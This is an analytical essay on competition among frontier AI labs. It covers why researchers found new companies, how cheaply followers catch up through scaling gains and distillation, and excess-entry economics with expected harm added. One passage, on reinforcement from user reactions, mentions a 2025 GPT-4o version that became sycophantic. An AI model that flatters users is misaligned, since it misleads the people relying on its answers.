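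Leonis thinks researchers leave when they believe in an idea more strongly than their employer does and can't get enough computing power to pursue it. Outside investors will pay for that computing power. Likomanova adds that the leading labs had more room for open-ended research before ChatGPT turned them into product companies. A researcher with an especially strong reputation may be able to raise money even without a company. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) describes talks over a $2 billion valuation for a venture that had no product or name.

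Success at the leading labs can therefore produce more rivals. A growing lab employs more potential founders, and its shares can make them rich enough to leave. To predict the next neolabs, Leonis advises looking at who is preparing to leave and how much their shares are worth. Anthropic's share sale in November may lead some employees to found rivals once they can freely sell their shares.

Founders also often cite disagreement over safety as a reason for leaving. Likomanova lists the conflict between fast product releases and long-term safety among the causes of the neolab boom. Anthropic is the best-known case. Its founders left OpenAI in late 2020 over concerns about safety, but a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima reports that personal grievances also played a part. Outsiders can rarely tell how much each motive mattered. The motive doesn't change the number of competitors,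 because a founder who leaves over safety still adds a company.

### From more entrants to more danger

Funding affects safety only if it produces frontier models. How many companies get the chance to build them depends on whether free entry attracts more firms than the market can use, and on whether investors stop paying when the returns don't come. xAI's record tests whether money can buy a place at the frontier, since the company bought computing power on a huge scale. The fate of companies that raised money before they had a product shows how often money succeeds in buying that place, and SpaceX's entry into the launch industry offers a comparison from outside AI. Cheap imitation could also let companies compete without raising billions.

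More companies at the frontier should mean smaller leads. Suppose n equally capable companies each reach a new capability at a random time within the same 12 months. The average gap between the first and second companies to do so is 12/(n + 1) months, which is three months for three companies and six weeks for seven. A new company that always trails by a year doesn't shorten the lead, so the number of close rivals matters more than the number of companies with funding.

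A smaller lead leaves less time for testing. A company that is three months ahead can spend three months testing its model and still release first. If it is only six weeks ahead, a competitor could release first while it runs the same tests. How tempted the company is to cut the tests short depends on how much it gains from being first and whether customers or governments would punish it for an unsafe release. Research on whether each added competitor makes a race more dangerous is relevant both to how leads shrink and to how companies lose testing time.

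Companies may also stop expecting one another to hold back. A developer that thinks someone will release an untested model anyway has less reason to delay its own, and its rivals can reason the same way. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks good intentions can't withstand this pressure, saying of the companies in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* (2026) that "even when they're led by people with goodwill, it's a question of survival". This part of the argument depends on small groups keeping safety norms better than large ones. If three companies break their promises as readily as seven, adding four does less harm than the argument implies.

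### The careful newcomer

Some founders reply that a company that takes safety seriously can improve the industry by joining it. According to Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the way the company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. Customers, employees and regulators would see that a successful company can take precautions and expect the same from its rivals. A research group that never sold a competitive model couldn't set this example.

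Amodei's main example is the responsible scaling policy, which requires Anthropic to add safeguards as its models' abilities become more dangerous. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei says that Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and that the other companies followed within months. He also says that Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT but chose to wait, at a real commercial cost.

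In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach (2026) points out that similar policies at rival companies don't prove that Anthropic caused them, since all of them faced pressure from regulators. The timing fits either explanation, because Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, two months after the leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House. It is also easier to copy a rival's written policy than its decision to delay a product. Even if Anthropic set the example, the benefit has to outweigh the effect of adding another strong competitor.

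Several founders have made much the same promise. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a return. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely, and in 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, left to start Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is a safe superintelligence. Each departure added a competitor and removed cautious people from the older company, where they might have argued for delay. This is so even though the founders may have been sincere, and may have been right about the company they left.

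Bengio now rejects the idea that safety-minded people should work at the frontier to improve it. The open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) draws on Bengio's experience of playing down the dangers to keep doing enjoyable work. A month earlier, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic quit the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). At least one person who had worked at both companies therefore no longer thought Anthropic, the careful newcomer, was careful enough, though one resignation can't show that Anthropic has failed to raise standards.

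## The view that latecomers can catch up cheaply

People who expect few frontier AI firms and people who expect many both tend to assume that a serious competitor needs billions of dollars, but they disagree about whether it can raise the money. Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, think a competitor can manage with far less. They think only the first company to reach a given level of ability pays the full price, and others can reach it months later for a small fraction of that.

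### The cost beside the market

Goldstein and Salib argue that whether a $1 billion training run keeps out new competitors depends on how its cost compares with the revenue it can bring in. They compare a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5, and perhaps $5 billion for answering ChatGPT's users, with the $13 billion or more in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. On those numbers, training costs less than 8% of revenue.

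This is the weakest step in their argument. The $1 billion covers only a final run, and final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2025 was about $17 billion, which was more than its revenue and about a third of the $50 billion for 2026. Goldstein and Salib blame the industry's losses on heavy investment in research and growth, and don't think earlier models failed to pay for themselves. They may be right, but a newcomer that wants to lead still has to match that investment. Their argument is much stronger for a company content to come second.

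### How much a small shortfall saves

A language model learns by predicting text, and its prediction error falls slowly as developers add compute. The relationship is roughly a power law,

L = k × C^(−α),

where L is the error, C is the training compute, and k and α are constants. Goldstein and Salib rely on a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, who put α at about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute reduces the error by only 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute.

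A company that can accept slightly lower quality can therefore spend much less. A model whose error is a fraction x higher than the leader's needs only (1 + x)^(−20) of the leader's compute, which is 38% if x is 5%.

Waiting saves money too, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given performance halves every eight months. After t months, a follower would pay

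leader's cost × (1 + x)^(−20) × 2^(−t/8).

For a leader that spent $1 billion, this gives:

| Follower's error compared with the leader's | At once | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $1,000m | $595m | $354m |
| 1% higher | $820m | $487m | $290m |
| 5% higher | $377m | $224m | $133m |
| 10% higher | $149m | $88m | $53m |

Waiting lowers training costs less than Goldstein and Salib suggest. They write that a model as good as the leader's is cheap to train six months later, but if the cost halves every eight months, it falls by only about 40% in that time. A tenfold saving from waiting alone would take more than two years. The cheap models in the table are both later and slightly worse than the leading ones.

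It is hard to say how much a customer would notice a 5% higher error. Customers care about what a model can do, and a small difference in prediction error might determine whether it finishes a long programming job or gets stuck. The compute savings also depend heavily on the exponent α. If α were 0.1, a model with 5% more error would need 61% of the leader's compute instead of 38%.

Suppose the leaders' training costs grow 3.5 times a year, the faster of the two measured trends. A company that now matches what the leaders could do a year ago pays 35% of what they paid then, or about a tenth of what they pay today. Staying six months behind costs about a third of what the leaders pay today. Any fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach, but because the leaders keep advancing, a company that wants to stay the same distance behind them will see its own bill grow 3.5 times a year too.

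### What the cheap models cost

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Nearly all of that cost was for the main stage of training, which took less than two months on 2,048 chips. OpenAI has said that GPT-4, clearly a weaker model, cost more than $100 million.

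The difference is close to what the eight-month halving predicts. Goldstein and Salib describe DeepSeek's model as arriving a year after GPT-4, but the gap was 21 months, long enough for costs to fall by 84%. That would reduce $100 million to $16 million, or Cottier and colleagues' amortised estimate of $40 million for GPT-4 to $6.5 million. DeepSeek's cost was somewhat lower than either figure, and cheaper computing probably explains part of the remaining difference.

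DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, as the company's report notes. It also excludes salaries and the training of R1, the DeepSeek reasoning model used to help train V3. A company that had to buy the 2,048 chips at $40,000 each, servers included, would have needed $82 million before it could start training. If the final run took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek spent between $25 million and $58 million in total on research compute.

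Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published figure leaves out research costs too, and that anyone can now build a model as good as V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research. This fairly answers people who call the $5 million misleading, but it also means that the price is low because somebody else has paid for the experiments.

Newer models have cost similar amounts. Mirendil (2026), a start-up that builds tools for AI research, reports that one researcher working with AI agents trained a coding model, Mirendil-Base, from scratch in three and a half months on less than $10 million of compute. The size of the team may matter as much as the compute bill, because staff are one of the largest costs of developing a model and agents that run the experiments could reduce that cost too. Mirendil calls the model competitive but doesn't name its competitors in the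 announcement, so the result is better evidence that a tiny team can train a useful model than that it can get near the leaders.

Another start-up, Magic, has spent even less. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about one-fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. The company then spent about $4 million on a model that predicted text better than every open base model available. A base model has only learned to predict text, and a developer must train it further before it can work as an assistant or an agent.

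### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on how far followers lag behind the leaders comes from open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several measurements of this gap. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has measured the gap in hacking ability.

| Test | Date of result | Lag behind the best closed models |
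|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overall index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI's overall index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking ability (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Assembling IKEA furniture from photos (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking ability (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag shows no clear trend. It grew slightly on Epoch AI's overall index, while AISI found that the lag in hacking, previously between six and ten months, had shrunk. Public tests may also understate the lag, since developers can train towards questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions.

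A lag of only a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short hacking tasks as a Claude model from February. But in April, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed models, although it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

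No latecomer has yet taken the lead by following cheaply. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

Even so, the Chinese companies are closer to the leaders than expected from their budgets. If the leaders' costs grow 3.5 times a year and the cost of a given ability halves every eight months, a company should be able to stay seven months behind by spending about a quarter as much as the leaders. Z.ai spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did on research compute. Part of the difference is that OpenAI spent some of its money on products and projects that don't raise test scores, but the Chinese developers are probably also getting help that doesn't appear in their accounts.

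### What followers take from the leaders

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might catch up. The company could have better ideas of its own, but testing ideas takes compute, and richer companies can test more ideas and pay more for researchers.

A latecomer could catch up by copying the leaders' methods. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Just knowing that something works saves a follower from trying many things that don't. But a new training run might take three months, and the leaders also advance during that time. They can also copy useful ideas from the followers. If copying replaced most experiments, followers would spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs than leaders do.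 Denain and Wu found a higher share at MiniMax than at OpenAI, but almost the same share at Z.ai as at OpenAI.

The most promising shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI estimates that distilling DeepSeek's R1 takes only about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Small models can't learn everything this way, though. On a set of competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on familiar tests than on other work, and a developer still needs to do its own trial-and-error training to build a strong reasoning model. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold,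 but probably not tenfold.

A saving of that size would roughly account for Z.ai's spending, which was about a sixth of what the cost trends imply for a seven-month lag. Either number could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so their agreement is weak evidence, but it makes distillation a plausible explanation for much of the difference.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The agencies called these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. Anthropic had made a similar accusation in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and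 MiniMax, which had used more than 24,000 fake accounts.

Before the September advisory, China's embassy in Washington had denied an earlier round of accusations, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reports. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). They were right that it is standard, since American companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But the Chinese companies are accused of distilling competitors' models, in secret and against the terms of use. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors in the developers' progress, while an American official said Washington considered it the main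 one.

Followers can catch up cheaply only if a leader spends heavily first. Matsuoka projects that the cost of reproducing the previous frontier could fall from tens of millions of dollars towards $5 million by 2030, even as the cost of a frontier run climbs past $18 billion. In this scenario, followers start from open-weight models released by others and improve them partly by distillation. If developers stopped releasing such models, or the leaders published less, following would cost more. The leaders could also reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers, but they would then lose sales to most of the people who would pay for those models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argues that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over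 time as companies get better at detecting distillation.

### Winning the leaders' customers

A follower with a good, cheap model still has to persuade people to use it. Goldstein and Salib think reinforcement learning has largely removed the advantage that leaders had from exclusive access to data from their millions of users. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress then depends mostly on how many good problems and practice environments a company's engineers can build. Training on users' reactions can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic.

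Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that user data could become important again if models have to learn jobs such as an electrician's by directing people on site. A newcomer has to pay engineers to build practice environments, but that is easier than acquiring a hundred million users.

Business customers may have a different reason to stay. A company that builds a product on one model learns how that model behaves and where it fails. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics to study a market in which this experience makes later versions of the same model cheaper to adapt, but not a rival's. A developer may then charge little at first so that its customers build up experience they would lose by leaving. Customers can switch more easily if most of what they have learned also applies to another model, and the paper doesn't measure how often it does.

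A follower's harder problem is that a model six months behind may be useless for the work that pays best. Matsuoka expects the market to split as the car market has, with cheap open models handling routine coding and drafting while a minority of customers pay a premium for the most reliable and capable systems. A slightly older model is nearly worthless for some jobs, such as finding the flaws in a bank's software before attackers with a newer model do. The leaders still earn far more than the Chinese developers.

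A six-month lag behind the frontier matters less once the trailing model is good enough for the job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over its release in January 2025. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year.

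### A short lead and a reason to hurry

Goldstein and Salib think the threat from followers is healthy. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that companies innovate most when they face some competition but can still profit from being ahead. A leader earns high profits for a few months until followers compete them away, then has to produce something better to earn them again.

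This cycle is a problem for safety. Suppose a leading company expects to earn extra profit from a new model until a follower matches it, on a date the leader can't affect. Each month the leader spends on further testing shortens the profitable period by a sixth if that date is six months away, and by a quarter if it is four months away.

The pressure to release quickly is weaker if followers can catch up only by distilling the finished model, because they can't start until the leader releases it. A month of testing then delays the leader's profits but doesn't shorten the period in which it earns them. A leader that fears distillation may even prefer to hold a model back. But in practice it also has to worry that one of its two or three rivals at the frontier might release a similar model for the followers to copy.

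Even if latecomers can catch up cheaply, there may be few companies at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib sketch a possible economy in 2045 with four leading AI companies, each taking in $10 trillion a year and keeping about 1% as profit because competition is so fierce. Customers in such a market could choose among dozens of cheap, capable models, while the four leaders decided when a new ability first appeared. The four might easily agree to withhold a dangerous ability, but this would protect the public only until a follower developed it independently. Goldstein and Salib sympathise with people who want to slow AI down for safety, but treat that as a separate question from market power. The two are hard to separate when the followers that keep prices low also limit how long the leaders can delay releasing a new ability.

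## Does free entry bring in too many AI companies?

Goldstein and Salib welcome new AI companies because competition keeps prices down and pushes the leaders to improve. Many economists also presume that entry is good. But when every firm has to pay a large fixed cost, free entry may attract more firms than are worth paying for, even if none of them is dangerous. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) worked out when this happens in *Free entry and social inefficiency*.

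Michael Spence in 1976, and Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz in 1977, had found that free entry could bring in too few firms when their products differ. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Martin Perry later found that it tends to bring in too many when all the firms sell the same thing. Mankiw and Whinston then explained both results with a single calculation, and Kotaro Suzumura and Kazuharu Kiyono published a similar theorem in 1987.

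### Why a profitable entrant can be a loss overall

A new company counts all its sales as a gain, including those to people who would otherwise have bought from a rival. Society gains little when these customers switch. Economists call this effect "business stealing".

Mankiw and Whinston assume identical firms that each pay a fixed cost to enter. Once they are in, the price stays above marginal cost, and each new firm causes the others to sell less, although total sales rise. The government can decide how many firms enter but not what they charge. One more firm then changes the total gain to customers and firms by roughly

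entrant's profit − (price − marginal cost) × sales lost by rivals.

The second term is a real loss because each of those sales was worth more to the customer than it cost to supply. Firms keep entering until the last one makes zero profit. Only the loss then remains, so the market would have been better off without that firm.

This reasoning assumes that the number of firms can be a fraction. Mankiw and Whinston prove that when it must be a whole number, free entry can also bring in too few firms, but never by more than one.

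### Seven companies where three would be best

Cournot competition is the standard model in which companies choose how much to supply. Let A be the highest price any customer would pay minus the marginal cost, and suppose each extra unit sold lowers the price by one. If the companies sell Q units in total, the price exceeds marginal cost by A − Q.

A company that sells q units earns (A − Q)q before its entry cost. Selling one more unit brings in A − Q but lowers the price of the q units it already sells by one each, so it stops when q = A − Q. With n identical companies, Q = nq, and therefore

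q = A/(n + 1).

The markup is also A/(n + 1), so each company earns A²/(n + 1)². If entering costs F, companies keep joining until

(n + 1)² = A²/F.

The best number for society is smaller. Customers' total gain, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay, is Q²/2. Adding the companies' profits gives a total of

W = (A²/2) × (1 − 1/(n + 1)²) − nF.

Another company adds about A²/(n + 1)³ to the first part and costs F, so the total is largest when

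(n + 1)³ = A²/F.

When A²/F is 64, the square root gives n + 1 = 8 and the cube root gives n + 1 = 4. Seven companies enter, and three would be best. If entry costs $10 billion, the totals are:

| Companies | Customers' gain | Profits after entry costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80bn | $150bn | $230bn |
| 2 | $142bn | $122bn | $264bn |
| 3 | $180bn | $90bn | $270bn |
| 4 | $205bn | $62bn | $267bn |
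| 7 | $245bn | $0 | $245bn |

The fourth company makes a profit of $15.6 billion, and customers gain $24.8 billion from lower prices. But the fourth company takes three-quarters of its sales from the other three, which lose $43.2 billion between them. Companies and customers together are therefore $2.8 billion worse off.

Customers gain $65 billion from having seven companies instead of three, so anyone who cares only about customers should prefer seven. The theorem gives equal weight to a dollar of profit and a dollar saved by a customer. If a dollar of profit is instead valued at less than about 72 cents of customer savings, seven companies are better than three. People who fear a concentration of wealth and power in a few AI companies may well want to discount profits by that much.

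The waste is also modest. Going from three companies to seven loses 7.8% of the value the market could produce if entry cost nothing and prices equalled marginal cost. As entry gets cheaper relative to the size of the market, the number of excess firms grows but the waste shrinks. In another of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, 26 firms enter where eight would be best, and the loss is 3.8%. Excess entry is therefore a bigger problem in capital-intensive industries, even though fewer firms can afford to enter.

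### Adding the risk of harm

The calculation so far leaves out people who neither buy nor sell AI. Suppose each company imposes an expected harm h on them, which it doesn't pay for. The number of entrants stays at seven, but the best number now satisfies

(n + 1)³ = A²/(F + h).

| Expected harm per company | Best number of companies | Total at the best number | Total with seven |
|---|---|---|---|
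| None | 3 | $270bn | $245bn |
| $5bn | 3 | $255bn | $210bn |
| $10bn | 2 | $244bn | $175bn |
| $35bn | 1 | $195bn | $0 |
| $70bn | 1 | $160bn | −$245bn |

If each company has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 billion per company. The loss from having seven companies is then $69 billion, compared with $25 billion if they are harmless. If the expected harm is $35 billion per company, having seven wipes out all the value of the market. For someone who thinks the chance is much greater than one in 10,000, the ordinary waste from excess entry is almost irrelevant.

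Mankiw and Whinston suggest discouraging entry with a tax, such as a licence fee. But a fee equal to the harm each company is expected to cause would be too low, because it wouldn't account for business stealing. If each company paid $10 billion for its expected harm, four would still enter when two would be best. Limiting entry to two would take a fee of more than $30 billion.

The table assumes that each company adds the same amount of harm. If companies cut back on safety as rivals get closer, the seventh may add more harm than the third did. But if two companies would cause the same accident by releasing similar models, stopping one of them might prevent very little harm.

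### When free entry brings in too few

An entrant can also create benefits it can't charge for. Some customers may like its product much better than any existing one, yet pay only slightly more for it. Mankiw and Whinston show that this effect works against business stealing and can outweigh it, as it always does in the version Spence studied.

In the example, seven companies would be the right number if each brought at least $8.5 billion of such uncounted benefits, or 85% of its entry cost. Expected harm has to be subtracted from those benefits, so if each company also caused $10 billion of expected harm, the best number would again be three.

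Another uncounted benefit is the knowledge that reaches other companies. If it helps rivals so much that each sells more after the newcomer arrives, the effect is the opposite of business stealing. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) shows that a Cournot market always attracts too few firms in this case.

Fierce price competition can keep out a useful company too. If a second entrant would push the price down to marginal cost, as in the earlier example of two companies with interchangeable models, it could not recover its $10 billion and would stay out. Yet two companies selling at marginal cost would create $300 billion in total value, against $230 billion for a monopoly.

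An agreement to keep prices high has the opposite effect. If every entrant joined a cartel that charged the monopoly price, customers would buy no more from sixteen companies than from one. Sixteen would still enter, and their entry costs would use up all the profit. The total would drop to $80 billion, the lowest of any harmless case here. A safety agreement that also raised prices could therefore be very wasteful unless something else limited entry.

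### Paying several times for the same discovery

Business stealing can happen in research as well as in sales. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, studied companies competing for a reward that goes only to the first to make a discovery. When deciding how much to spend, each company ignores that its better chance of winning comes partly from lowering its rivals' chances. With a fixed number of companies, each therefore spends more than is best for society. If small research programmes are also less efficient than somewhat larger ones, free entry brings in too many companies.

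A simpler version with fixed budgets shows how large the waste can be. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 billion, all of which goes to the winner. Each company pays $10 billion to try and would take two years on average by itself. Companies can succeed at any moment, independently of one another, so n companies together succeed n times as fast. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the total expected value is

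$100bn × 0.5n/(0.1 + 0.5n) − $10bn × n.

The total benefit, net of the companies' costs, is largest with one company, at $73 billion. But nine companies can enter before the next would expect a loss, and the net benefit is then only $8 billion. The extra eight companies cut the average wait for the discovery from two years to less than three months. Having it sooner is worth about $14 billion, but the eight companies cost $80 billion.

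The result depends heavily on the assumption that the winner receives the discovery's full value. If society gained five times as much as the winner, three companies would be best, and if it gained about 40 times as much, nine would be. A cure for a common disease might be worth that much more to society than to its developer, but a model that arrives slightly before a very similar one almost certainly isn't. The example also assumes that every approach will eventually work. If some won't, funding several different ones makes more sense.

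Economists disagreed about how a company responds to more rivals. In Loury's model, each company commits its research money at the start and spends less when it has more rivals. In *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, Lee and Wilde (1980) assumed instead that companies keep spending until one wins, and found that each spends more when it has more rivals. AI companies do some of both, since they sign contracts for chips years ahead but can adjust other research spending as they go.

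Followers match a new AI model within months, so being first usually brings a temporary advantage rather than a whole market. Ordinary model releases are therefore less wasteful than the example suggests. The race models fit better if the companies or their investors expect the first company to build AGI to take nearly everything. Investors who buy a 1% chance of a $5 trillion company are making a similar bet.

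### What studies of other industries found

Radio is convenient for measuring excess entry because a station's costs barely depend on how many people listen. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999), Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel used data on advertising prices, audiences and station counts in 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how much listening and revenue changed with the number of stations. They inferred the stations' costs from the fact that the existing stations could stay in business and one more presumably couldn't.

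Free entry wasted 45% of the radio industry's revenue compared with the best number of stations, according to the published version (an earlier draft put it at 40%). That estimate counted the gains to stations and advertisers but not to listeners, who pay nothing. Advertisers paid 4.5 cents for each hour a person listened. The actual number of stations would have been right if an hour of extra programmes was worth about three times that to the listener.

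The estimate also treated all stations as equally close competitors. In *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015) allowed a country station to take more listeners from another country station than from a news station. With this change, they found that 163 markets in 2001 had about twice as many stations as would be best for stations and advertisers, compared with four times as many under the older method.

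They also found signs of too much spending on quality. In at least 80% of the markets with a high-quality station, turning one into a cheaper, lower-quality station would have raised the total. The reverse change was never clearly worthwhile. Since frontier AI companies compete mainly by outspending each other on quality, as in Sutton's theory, too much spending per company could matter as much as having too many companies.

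Entry didn't lower prices at all among American estate agents. They typically charged about 6% of a house's price, whatever the price was, so when house prices rose, they earned more per sale for the same work. Hsieh and Moretti (2002), in *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?*, used census data for 282 metropolitan areas in 1980 and 1990 to compare cities where land prices had risen by different amounts. Where land became more expensive, more people became agents, each agent sold fewer houses per hour worked, and agents' real wages stayed the same.

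*The Tragedy of the Commission* (Hsieh 2005) compares real estate agents in Boston and Minneapolis. Houses cost about $100,000 in both cities in 1980. By 1990 the price had doubled in Boston but not in Minneapolis, and the average Boston agent's sales had fallen from 6 houses to 3.3, while an agent in Minneapolis still sold 6.6. Agents in both cities were therefore selling about $660,000 worth of houses each. Hsieh estimated that $8.2 billion of the $16 billion that agents earned nationwide in 1990 was waste.

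The money only moved from house sellers to agents, so it wasn't wasted. The loss is the work or leisure that the new agents gave up to compete for it (Autor 2016, *Lecture Note 9 — Applied Competitive Analysis*). Hsieh and Moretti couldn't completely rule out that better service justified some of this loss. But houses in more expensive cities sold faster, and buyers spent only slightly longer searching, so the extra agents probably weren't doing much more for each client.

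Barwick and Pathak (2011), in *The Costs of Free Entry*, examined service directly, using records of 257,923 listings handled by 10,088 agents around Boston between 1998 and 2007. Having more agents didn't make houses more likely to sell or make them sell sooner. The additional agents mostly took business from experienced agents, whose listings sold more often. Barwick and Pathak estimated that halving the commission would cut entry by a third and increase the number of houses each agent sold by 73%.

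These results are strong for radio and estate agents, but companies in those industries don't do much research that their rivals can use. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to separate the help that a company's research gives other companies from the business it takes from them. They used patents to find companies working on similar technology, and sales to find companies competing in the same markets. Two companies can use similar technology but sell in different markets, or the reverse, so the two effects can be told apart.

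To check that research was causing the effects, they used changes in state and federal tax incentives, which altered research spending for reasons unrelated to its likely success. They found that society's return on research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) extended the data to 2015, covered 1,985 companies, and estimated a return of 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the company. Research reduced the market value of direct competitors, but its benefits to others were larger.

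This is the best evidence against the idea that competing AI companies mostly waste one another's money. But it measures the value of another dollar of research rather than another company. If Anthropic can use the dollar as well as a start-up can, the spillover is a reason to fund more research, not more laboratories. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research brought lower returns to society, because these firms tended to work in technological niches that few others could learn from.

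### How well the theorem fits AI companies

Each company clearly pays the fixed cost, even if a rival has already done nearly the same work. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this work is truly duplicated, since companies rarely publish failed experiments. Two laboratories that train similar models may also learn different things.

Prices probably also exceed marginal cost, judging by Goldstein and Salib's comparison of OpenAI's revenue with the cost of answering its users. This gap pays for research and attracts entrants.

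Business stealing is harder to establish. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used ratings from LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the best and tenth-best models shrank by 53%, and the number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4 times. With a 100-point gap, people would prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time.

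Customers also spread out across developers. Raman and colleagues found that the "effective number" of developers on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If one company has half the market and two others have a quarter each, the effective number is 2.7 rather than 3, because the shares are unequal.

These figures suggest that customers will readily use a newcomer's model if it is good enough. But OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and it automatically selects the model for some requests. Someone who has used ChatGPT for three years, or a bank that has tested its software with Claude, may be much slower to switch.

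Market shares can't measure how much business the newcomers took, either. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold while the competition was getting closer, but the newcomers could still have taken business from it, because the theorem only requires that Anthropic would have sold more without them. Chips were scarce, so Anthropic may not have been able to serve many more customers, in which case some of the newcomers' sales were additional. But if the newcomers bought chips that Anthropic would otherwise have used, they still took business from it by limiting how many customers it could serve.

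New AI companies also take staff from existing ones. When a newcomer hires a researcher for $100 million, the loss is whatever the researcher would have achieved in the old job, not the pay itself. Few people can lead a large training run, so another company mostly rearranges them, and each group then has to build its own tools and repeat the others' mistakes. The move is worthwhile if the old employer was ignoring a good idea.

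Differences between models weaken the case for excess entry, though less than in radio. Raman and colleagues compared developers on eight kinds of task after adjusting for overall strength. Google and Meta did relatively well at creative writing and long conversations, and relatively badly at coding and mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic belonged to a different group. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and task, the developer's quarterly scores were either always above or always below what was expected.

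However, those specialities have become less pronounced since their peak. Developers improved most where they were weakest. A developer that was ten points further behind the leader on a task gained almost five more points on that task with its next release. Raman and colleagues caution that a different pattern of scores doesn't necessarily make a model more useful to anyone. A company that enters with another general-purpose coding assistant adds much less variety than one that works on a problem the leaders have neglected.

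Spillovers vary even more between companies. Developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models by August 2026, according to a Hugging Face count cited by Xu and colleagues. Alibaba can't collect most of the value of that work, so the market may reward companies like it too little. A secretive laboratory creates fewer spillovers, mainly through staff who leave and rivals who distil its models. A company that relies on other companies' discoveries receives spillovers but creates few. Openness also spreads any dangerous abilities, and those spillovers add to the expected harm.

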